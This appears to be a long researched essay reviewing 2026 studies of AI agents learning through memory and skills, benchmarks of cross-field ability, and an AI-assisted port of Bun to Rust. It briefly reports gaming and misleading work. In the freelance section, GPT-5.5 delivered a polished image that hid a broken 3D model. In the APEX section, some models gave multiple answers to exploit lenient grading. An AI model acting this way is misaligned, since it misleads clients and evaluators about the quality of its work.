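Today's leading agents have frozen weights, but they can still learn on the job if their later input includes lessons from earlier work. Patel and his critics disagree about how much agents can improve this way, and in 2026 several research teams began to measure it.

The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to keep its whole history in the input. Before each new task, the model reads everything it has done so far and how it turned out. When the history gets too long, a program replaces the older parts with a summary.

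Notes take up less room. The agent can write them itself, or a separate program can pick out facts, store them and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to the next task. Either way, the agent loses any detail left out of the notes.

An agent can also store skills, which are documents that each give instructions for one kind of task. Some come with a script, a short program that the agent can run again. A skill for monthly accounts might list the steps in order and include a script that matches payments to invoices. Skills are easy to copy from one agent to another. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a collection of more than 200,000 skills.

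Agents with frozen weights were improving through memory as early as 2023. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent that did tasks in a simulated world, such as growing a plant. It got better over repeated attempts, and its memory of other tasks raised its first-attempt score on a new task by 13 points.

### The same agent with and without memory

Many tests of memory check only whether a model can find facts in a long conversation or document and reason about them. *AgentCL*, published by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues in June 2026, uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether an agent builds up reusable experience, improves as it goes, and keeps irrelevant experience from getting in the way.

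A good score at the end of a series of tasks doesn't prove that the agent learned anything, because a strong model might have done just as well at the start. In *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues therefore ran every agent both with and without its memory of earlier tasks, across six fields.

| Field | Tasks | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database is organised |
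| Software bugs | 19 | Where two projects keep their main code and how to test it |
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | How fast sales of each kind of product grow in each city |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival, across studies that record them differently |
| Poker | 120 | How each opponent plays |

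Two or three experts reviewed each field's tasks to check that they were realistic and that experience ought to help. The main measure is the normalised gain:

gain = (r_stateful − r_stateless) ÷ (r_max − r_stateless)

Here r_stateful is the agent's average score with memory, r_stateless is its average without, and r_max is the highest average possible. If an agent scores 0.55 with memory and 0.40 without, and the maximum is 1, the gain is

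(0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.25

The agent has made a quarter of the improvement that was open to it. If memory makes an agent worse, the gain is negative.

### Forty questions about one database

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so an agent that answers correctly after three queries scores 0.8.

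Asawa and colleagues made the database awkward in ways that real ones often are. Electronics reviews are in a table named "g2_reviews", and a column named "vrf" records whether the reviewer bought the product. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that has kept these facts needs one query to answer it, while an agent starting afresh needs two or three.

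After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains. Musical instruments get a new table of product details, while the old table remains under a different name with some rows missing. An agent that keeps using the old price column will get wrong answers without an error message.

The best performer was Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without, a gain of 43.6 percent. But Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep mistaken early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Passing a memory test doesn't rule this out, because an agent can remember an outdated fact. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* therefore introduces ImprintBench, which separately tests whether a system updates outdated beliefs.

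### Plain history against purpose-built memory

Across all six fields, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 percent, with its whole history in the input. The next table compares this method with three kinds of notes: a notepad that the model keeps for itself; Mem0, a program that stores and retrieves facts automatically; and ACE, which maintains a playbook and revises it after each task.

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
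|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. The gains support this for Sonnet 4.6 and mostly for GPT-5.4, though Mem0 matched plain history. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with plain history.

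The averages combine fields with very different results. Claude Code gained 65 percent in sales forecasting, but no agent learned much from the disease studies. In poker, memory often made performance worse. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 times the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it started each hand afresh, but 115 times when it kept a notepad.

Some agents also overreacted to new evidence. After one year's feedback, one agent decided that it had been too optimistic about sales of a bed in New York, and forecast sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. A year later it decided that it had been too pessimistic, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. An experienced sales manager would have given one year's result less weight. Like agents that cling to old beliefs, agents that overreact misjudge how much weight to give new experience.

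All these figures come from the paper. The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has slightly different ones, with a top gain of 24.1 percent. In late November 2026, it listed no models released after spring 2026. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, is also helping to measure how well people do on some of the tasks. Until those results are out, nobody can tell whether a 25 percent gain is poor compared with what a new employee would achieve.

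### Twelve hours on a single task

*EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by ByteDance's Seed research team, instead measures how an agent's score rises over at least 12 hours of work on one difficult task. The 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, mathematical proofs, games and office work, and took experts an average of 57 hours each. The agent can test its work without limit and submit it to a separate judge for feedback. The team collected about 38,000 hours of agents' work on these tasks.

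Progress on a single task is jerky. In one 12-hour run, an agent tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves and submitted 224 versions, of which only 27 noticeably improved its best score. Averaged over all the tasks, however, progress follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S(t) is the average of the best scores reached within t hours, and S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. The agent reaches half the ceiling after t_mid hours, and β sets how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after 2 hours, 48.1 after 6 and 51.3 after 12. A curve through just those three points has S_max ≈ 55.4, t_mid ≈ 0.79 and β ≈ 0.93.

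| Hours | (0.79 ÷ t)^0.93 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 55.4 ÷ 1.42 = 39.0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 55.4 ÷ 1.15 = 48.1 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 55.4 ÷ 1.08 = 51.3 |
| 24 (extrapolated) | 0.04 | 55.4 ÷ 1.04 = 53.2 |

By this calculation, another 12 hours would add only about 2 points, and no amount of time would raise the average above 55.4 out of 100. The ByteDance team cautions that this ceiling describes the times it measured and may not be an absolute limit. But the same kind of curve also fitted smaller sets of runs lasting 28 and 72 hours.

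The team's explanation is that each part of a task an agent solves helps it with the rest but leaves fewer parts to solve. If x is the share of the attainable score the agent has reached so far, its progress for each equal percentage increase in time is proportional to x(1 − x). This product is 0.25 when the agent is halfway to the attainable score and 0.09 when it is nine-tenths of the way.

An agent's best score could also rise by luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. To check, the team gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both in one continuous run and in six separate two-hour runs with only the best result counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1. The agent could also learn within each two-hour run, so the 6.9-point difference measures only the value of the experience lost in the restarts.

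The team also compared models on 18 tasks where they all started with similar scores, and defined learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and the trend across the leading models is that it doubles roughly every three months. Part of this increase may come from better programming or fewer careless errors, which would also raise a score quickly. But a larger share of the newer models' submissions improved their scores, so the increase didn't come only from submitting more often.

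EdgeBench doesn't measure whether what an agent learns on one task helps it on the next. An accountant who spends 12 hours on one client's accounts should need less time for the next client's, but EdgeBench wouldn't measure that kind of improvement. It also can't detect forgetting, because it counts only the best score so far, which can't fall.

### Can agents write their own instructions?

Patel's saxophone comparison implies that notes are a poor way to pass on a skill. Zhong and colleagues tested how useful written skills are for office and computer tasks, such as filling in court forms, scheduling meetings and analysing financial data. They chose 20 tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill but could do with one written by a person. An AI model then wrote a skill for each task after seeing one example, and an agent running Sonnet 4.6 used it on several versions of the task.

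Without skills, the agent succeeded 10 percent of the time. With human-written skills, it succeeded 74.5 percent of the time. Skills written by AI models raised the rate to between 27 and 31 percent on average, depending on the method. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8 percent, so it closed

(38.8 − 10.2) ÷ (74.5 − 10.2) = 44 percent

of the gap. The large gap is partly a result of how Zhong and colleagues chose the tasks, since they required the human skills to work. Even so, it shows that written instructions can carry much of what these tasks require, and that the agents' weakness lay in writing them.

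Neither more powerful models nor more examples reliably produced better skills. In one test on office tasks, skills based on one example worked 57 percent of the time, while those based on five worked 28 percent of the time, apparently because they were too general to be useful. Nearly all the AI-written skills were plain instructions, whereas about a third of the human-written ones included scripts.

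When a model revised its skills four times using only its own judgment, its success on the office tasks rose briefly and then fell sharply. When it could question a teacher who had seen the human-written skills, its success kept rising. In the main comparison, which had fewer rounds, the teacher gave no overall advantage, partly because the agent ignored about 40 percent of the resulting skills. A firm that wants its agent to improve may therefore have to provide a supervisor.

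Newer models seem to make better use of notes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that keeping notes in files improved the model's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The importance of this result depends on how much the notes helped Opus 4.8, because a threefold advantage could mean 6 percent against 2, or 60 against 20. The board-game result that Ou reported for Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models also suggests that newer models learn from practice. However, lessons from a game stay valid because its rules are fixed, and lessons about a firm's customers may not.

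### A day's ordinary tasks, one after another

Continual Learning Bench contains only tasks designed to reward memory. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, November 30, 2026) instead tested agents on ordinary tasks from existing tests, with up to 40 tasks in one session. Some agents handled email, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone, and others fixed a series of bugs in one software project. For comparison, each agent also did every task from a fresh start.

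Experience made the agents quicker but not more accurate. They wrote between 20 and 60 percent less text per task, and on the software tasks they inspected fewer files before making changes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about as accurate on average as when they started fresh, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Results also became less consistent. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4's average accuracy hardly changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. An employer who needs payroll to be right every month would care more about consistency than about average accuracy.

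Some of the errors came from scripts that agents kept and reused. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script worked for that task, and the agent reused it for later ones without checking whether the phone had more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77 percent of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 87 percent with scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues didn't assign the scripts at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

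Giving the models room for five times as much history made them worse at the software tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its fresh-start accuracy, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points below its own. But in EdgeBench, the same increase raised Opus 4.8's score by 4 to 6 points. Although the models and tasks differed, a likely reason for the opposite results is that EdgeBench's history comes from a single task and is almost all relevant, while much of what an agent did for earlier tasks is a distraction.

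Froger and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model in long sessions, rewarding it for results on later tasks as well as the current one. They trained it only on phone tasks and tested it on the software tasks. This model scored 6.0 points lower when it worked in one long session than when it started each task fresh, compared with a drop of 21.9 points for the same model trained on separate tasks. It also tested its work more than twice as often. Developers can therefore train a model before release to handle experience better afterwards, even though its weights no longer change. This supports Greenblatt's view that on-the-job learning doesn't need a fundamentally different method.

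### Research tasks and longer assignments

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in research. They gave five agents short series of related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind a set of measurements, with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of that time, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that didn't by 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

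Only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final result with memory, scoring 7.6 points higher. Opus 5, the stronger model, did slightly worse with memory. It had less to gain because it already scored about 80 without memory, compared with 70 for Sonnet 4.6. As models improve, memory may therefore add less on tasks that a capable model can work out without prior experience.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether agents benefited from the content of their memories. Before each forecasting problem, an agent received summary cards from earlier experiments on related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. Relevant cards changed how the agents searched, but the final results were mostly no better than with irrelevant cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card gave similar improvements over no cards. An improvement after adding memory therefore doesn't prove that the agent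 used the lessons in it.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 roles. In one series, an engineer's agent works out which bug fixes affect a company's chip, adapts and tests them, then writes warnings for customers, using its earlier findings throughout. The agent must pass each assignment to receive the next.

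With feedback and a second try after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series. Assignments that an agent doesn't reach count as failures, which lowers the percentage. Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or 76 percent.

The agent's chance of passing the next assignment was 66 percent after the first, 69 percent after the second, 85 percent after the third and 70 percent after the fourth. These figures don't show whether it was learning. Later assignments have longer checklists, which should lower the pass rate, but the agent reaches them only in the series it finds easier, which should raise it. Separating learning from ability would require a second run with the agent's memory wiped before each series, and the exam's creators haven't yet reported one.

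### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as improvement. In Continual Learning Bench, an agent scores higher on the database and software tasks if it takes fewer steps, so an agent that only gets quicker has a positive gain. Froger and colleagues measured accuracy and effort separately and found that effort fell but accuracy did not rise. Qin and colleagues likewise found faster progress but mostly similar final results. The studies agree more than their headline figures suggest, because experience saved agents time on at least some tasks in all three.

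Experience improved the quality of the work most clearly when it supplied information the agent couldn't get again. In the sales task, the agent sees one shop's figures each year, and the company then discards them. In radio monitoring, a transmitter that is silent today may have been active last week. An agent without memory can't recover this information by working harder. But a software project is still there to read, so a new agent can usually find out what an experienced one remembers.

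Many professions involve both knowledge that is on record and knowledge that an agent has to remember. An accounting agent can look up last year's invoices in the firm's records. But if a client once explained over the phone why a payment was late, the agent has to remember it or ask again. Results so far suggest that agents with frozen weights can benefit from such facts if someone stores them, but are still bad at judging when an old lesson no longer applies.

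The series were also short compared with a job. Qin and colleagues used three to five problems, and Froger and colleagues used at most 40 tasks, which a bookkeeper might do in two days. Patel complained that models don't improve over months as employees do, and none of these studies followed an agent in one job for that long.

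## How far ability carries across kinds of work

An AI that learns little on the job could still do the job well if training on other work had already taught it most of what it needs. If practice at mathematics makes a model better at law, developers have far fewer skills to train, and the model may be able to work in professions too small for anyone to build training for.

In 2022, DeepMind showed that one network could at least hold many unrelated skills. Its Gato network, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent*, used the same set of about 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist systems, and reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of them. It was less clear whether the skills helped one another. Earlier training generally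 helped Gato learn new tasks, but it didn't help with the Atari game Boxing, which looked unlike anything in the earlier training data.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 language models trained to reason and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. When they trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its results in other fields, while training it to copy worked solutions often made them worse. In another 2025 study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models in six areas. The models' performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, improved with training in other areas. Their performance on logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved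 much only with training on the same kind of task. This suggests that training in other areas may do little to improve a model's accounting, which relies heavily on tables.

Working habits may carry over more easily than knowledge. For example, Froger and colleagues trained a model on long series of phone tasks, and it also improved on long series of software tasks.

### Games without instructions

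*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a test of how well an agent copes with something new. The agent faces an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and no stated goal. It has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The designers left out language and outside knowledge, so an agent can't rely on what it has read. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, whereas the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

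In the earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and must apply it to a new case. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on all three tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
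| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the pattern puzzles but failed almost completely at the games, as Inkling 2 Small did four months later. So the ability to find a pattern in fixed examples carried over poorly to a closely related test. The best models' scores on the games then rose from under 8 percent to almost 100 percent in two months. The models may have become better at learning in general, or their developers may have trained them on thousands of similar games. The games used for scoring weren't public, but training on similar ones would still help.

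The scores also depend on how much a model can retain while it plays. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, scored 54.8 percent in this set-up at its "high" effort setting and 62.7 percent at its maximum. With the same weights, it scored 99.9 percent at "high" when it could also reuse its earlier hidden reasoning and OpenAI's software condensed long sessions. As in the tests of memory, the notes left out useful information that a fuller record kept.

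ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the fuller memory, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In another set-up, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, and then one for dealing with guards on patrol. This is skill-building on a small scale, though the human players had no such tools.

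Successful people and AI agents seem to learn the games somewhat differently. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes recordings of people thinking aloud as they played. Half of 144 successful human attempts included a qualitative description of how something in the game worked, compared with 14.3 percent of 119 successful attempts by AI agents. People also explored more often without a definite hypothesis. Astra's notes were closer to algebra, recording positions, lengths and sequences of moves. Exact notation suits games whose rules never vary, but it may be less useful for working out what a client wants.

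Patel proposed measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. GPT-6 does very well on this measure, but he doesn't think it could edit his videos. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence either, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### An exam drawn from 55 fields

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam to cover nearly the whole range of digital work. They started from the US government's classification of occupations, removed sectors whose main work is physical, and sorted the rest into 55 fields in 13 groups. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Adding a colour filter to a video is too small a task to qualify, but moving a running cheetah from one video into a race in another is large enough, because the agent has to track the animal, cut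 it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

The agent works on a remote computer with the relevant software, and a program usually compares its output with the expert's. Many tasks score zero unless the work meets a certain condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine earn no marks if the tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of the cut. A full pass requires everything to be right, but partly correct work can still count towards the average score.

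The public tasks fall into three tiers, and a few belong to more than one. The table shows the best full pass rate in Sun and colleagues' paper and Claude Opus 5.5's later result on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. Both columns refer to the first version of the exam.

| Tier | Tasks | How the designers chose them | Best in the paper | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Agents could already do them in part | 38.1% | 53.7% |
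| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one from every field | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest | 2.6% | 15.8% |

The paper reports that agents fully passed less than 1 percent of the hardest tier's tasks on average. The rate is low partly because the tier consists of tasks that most agents failed. The average also covers only models older than Opus 5.5, which passed 6 of the tier's 38 tasks. The middle tier is a better guide to breadth because it covers every field, whether or not agents do well there. Opus 5.5 fully passed about a third of the tasks in that tier.

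Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* uses a different set of 122 tasks than the first version. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led its leaderboard with 47.5 percent, just ahead of Fable 5.2 with 46.9 and Qwen 4 with 46.7. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the first version. Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent of the first version overall and 43.4 percent of v1.1, so changing the tasks alone raised its score by about five points.

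Scores in the first version differed widely between fields. Sun and colleagues averaged the partial-credit scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in each group of fields. Computing and mathematics, along with agriculture and the environment, scored highest, at roughly 55 to 85 percent. Business and law scored 50 to 55 percent, and education scored below 25. The two models come from rival companies but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Sun and colleagues suggest that both had far more training on work close to programming than on specialised professional work. The education tasks may also be harder, and some fields have very few tasks. Version 1.1 has only two tasks in law and two in education, so a single task moves the pass rate in either field by 50 points.

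Sun and colleagues classified the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in the coding agent Claude Code, and attributed about three-quarters of the failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent could write and run programs well enough, but it lacked knowledge of the field. It tended to write a quick script instead of opening the software that professionals use. GPT-5.5 passed 82 percent of an established test of command-line work, but only 23.3 percent of the exam's tasks that run on the same kind of system. Those tasks are longer and harder, so not all of the drop comes from moving to new fields.

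### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, mainly design, animation, architecture, audio and similar work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent. By February 2026 the best rate was about 4 percent. Less than eight months after the launch it was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave that model's rate as 41.3 percent.

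Better test conditions explain part of the early rise. At first, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By the time Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But the models also differed under the same conditions, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent. The latest jump is also large compared with the same company's earlier model, Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9 percent.

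One project required an architect's floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block without textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. An AI judge also missed flaws, passing GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as people did, partly because it was bad at using the software needed to inspect the files.

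Agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so the time people need is a poor guide to what is hard for an AI here. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game among the quick jobs that agents still could not do, while they finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take people hours. We would expect this unevenness if ability stays close to what the models were trained on, but it would also appear if music requires senses the models lack.

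### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote the tasks, such as pricing a quote for medical equipment, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It puts the agent in a simulated office with email, spreadsheets and many irrelevant files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviews both tests and the Remote Labor Index.

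| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Where they come from | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Irrelevant files included? | No | No | Yes |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

On GDPval, experts thought the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's on 74 percent of tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports newer scores from Mercor's own runs, which aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Opus 5.5 scored 88.3 percent on the public tasks and 75.8 percent on an extended version with 132 new tasks.

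Part of that drop may be because the new tasks are harder, but its size differs a good deal between models. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the public tasks (86.6 percent to 85.9) but much lower on the extended version (68.7 to 76.4). This may be because some models have adapted more closely to the public tasks than others, in which case high scores there partly reflect familiarity.

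In January, the best score in the first APEX-Agents results was 24.0 percent (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 84.2 percent, but on a version of the test that Mercor had revised (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). Some models had been giving several answers to questions that had only one, and the old grading software looked only for the right one. The new software gives such responses no credit. Mercor also cut the test to 80 tasks per profession and added missing information to the files, which raised scores overall. Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6 percent, so models have improved since then. But not all of the rise from 24 to 84 percent comes from better models.

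Bennett and colleagues also checked whether agents could repeat their successes. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the leading models, passed all four attempts at 56.3 percent of the tasks. In some failures, an agent that had found the client's preferences in an email on one attempt didn't look for them on the next.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives the best scores on the older version of its test as 67.9 percent in law, 67.3 percent in consulting and 55.7 percent in banking. The best model scored only 27.4 percent on a test of 1,749 legal tasks that Mercor runs with the legal AI company Harvey, so the higher law score doesn't mean that AI can do about two-thirds of a lawyer's work. In finance, the best score was 71.5 percent on Mercor's accounting test but 15.8 percent on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. Since two tests of the same profession can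 differ by 40 points, a gap that large between two professions may come from the tests rather than from how well AI does each kind of work.

Scores for the same model across different tests are more informative. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 86.7 percent on the public GDPval tasks, level with GPT-6 Astra, but only 3.26 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3 may come partly from the set-up, which made a large difference to Astra's score. Even so, the comparison suggests that a model can do well-specified office tasks without being good at working out an unfamiliar situation. This fits Patel's view that developers add office skills through training. A high GDPval score is therefore weak evidence that a model is a general learner.

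### What the tests leave out

In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Nobody changes the brief halfway through or has to be persuaded that it is wrong. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the agent exactly the information it needs. That is fairly realistic for freelance work, but an accountant usually has to find out which of a client's records matter and whether any are missing.

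Brand and Burnham think that even perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital job. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do, so high scores are better evidence that jobs will change than that AI will replace workers.

Epoch AI tried to come closer to a real workplace by giving models tasks from its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judging them as it would judge an employee. In February 2026, an AI failed every task that one of its researchers set. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average, but on a larger set of tasks, so the two results don't measure the rate of progress. Even the newer models that Hong tested in November fell short of the employee standard.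 Models that score close to 90 percent on GDPval's public tasks may therefore still need someone to finish or correct much of their work.

### One general ability or many separate lessons?

The strongest evidence for general ability is that scores on many tests rise together. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and the new model did better on every test the company reported for both.

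| Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated robot | 27.6% | 64.9% | 37.3 |
| Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% | 28.6 |
| Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
| Scientific research tasks | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 |
| Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 |
| Office tasks (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 |

When a model's scores rise together on tasks as different as steering a robot and following a business workflow, general improvement is a natural explanation, but training in many fields at once could produce the same pattern. Mercor, for example, sells developers more than 50,000 practice tasks in over 30 fields, written by the same network of experts that writes its tests. A model that has practised on such tasks should do better in banking, law and consulting even if skill in one field doesn't carry over to the others.

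Gaps in performance between fields don't settle how far ability carries across them either, because even a general learner would perform unevenly if some fields were harder or if its vision or software limited it. People with good general ability are also better at some jobs than others, mostly because of what they have practised.

A better test would compare fields that developers have trained for with fields they have not. The useful number is

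carry-over = gain in untrained fields ÷ gain in trained fields

Suppose a new model's average score rises from 40 to 60 percent in the fields its developer trained it for. If its average in other fields rises from 40 to 58 percent, the carry-over is 18 ÷ 20, or 90 percent, and most of the improvement is general. If that average rises only to 44 percent, the carry-over is 20 percent, and most of the improvement is limited to the fields it was trained for. The two groups of fields should start from similar scores, because a field already at 90 percent can't gain 20 points.

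Outsiders rarely know what a developer has trained for, but Agents' Last Exam gives them a rough way to guess. Sun and colleagues found that 16 major earlier tests, taken together, did not cover 13 of the exam's 55 fields at all. Developers had less reason to train for those 13, at least before the exam came out. If scores in those fields rise as fast from one model to the next as scores in the other 42, that would be good evidence of general ability. The public exam has too few tasks per field to show this, but its designers have kept more than 1,000 other tasks private.

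How far ability carries over matters most for small professions. A model good enough for accounting would soon be useful to piano tuners' bookkeepers and maritime insurance adjusters if nearly all of its ability carried over, but it would need separate training for each if almost none did.

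## What has happened in professions where AI is already strong

An AI's skills change a profession only when people use them. Programming, mathematics, science and radiology are good places to look for such changes, because AI already does some of their central tasks about as well as trained people.

### Programming

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust automatically rejects several kinds of memory error that had been crashing Bun. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this by hand (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

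An early version of the model Claude Fable 5 wrote the new code, with up to 64 copies working at once. One copy translated each file, two others checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files, started it on the rest, and spent most of the 11 days reading the output. When the copies began to overwrite each other's work, he changed their instructions. He also decided when the result was good enough to adopt. The project still took a skilled person. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" (Willison, 2026).

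The project suited AI unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through. One cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. Most programming also involves deciding what the software should do, which existing tests can't determine.

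The AI work cost about $165,000 at public prices, which is probably much less than three engineers' pay for a year. But Sumner says his team would never have done the job by hand, and would have kept fixing the crashes one at a time. So the port didn't take a year's work away from anyone. Sumner has an interest in the result, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

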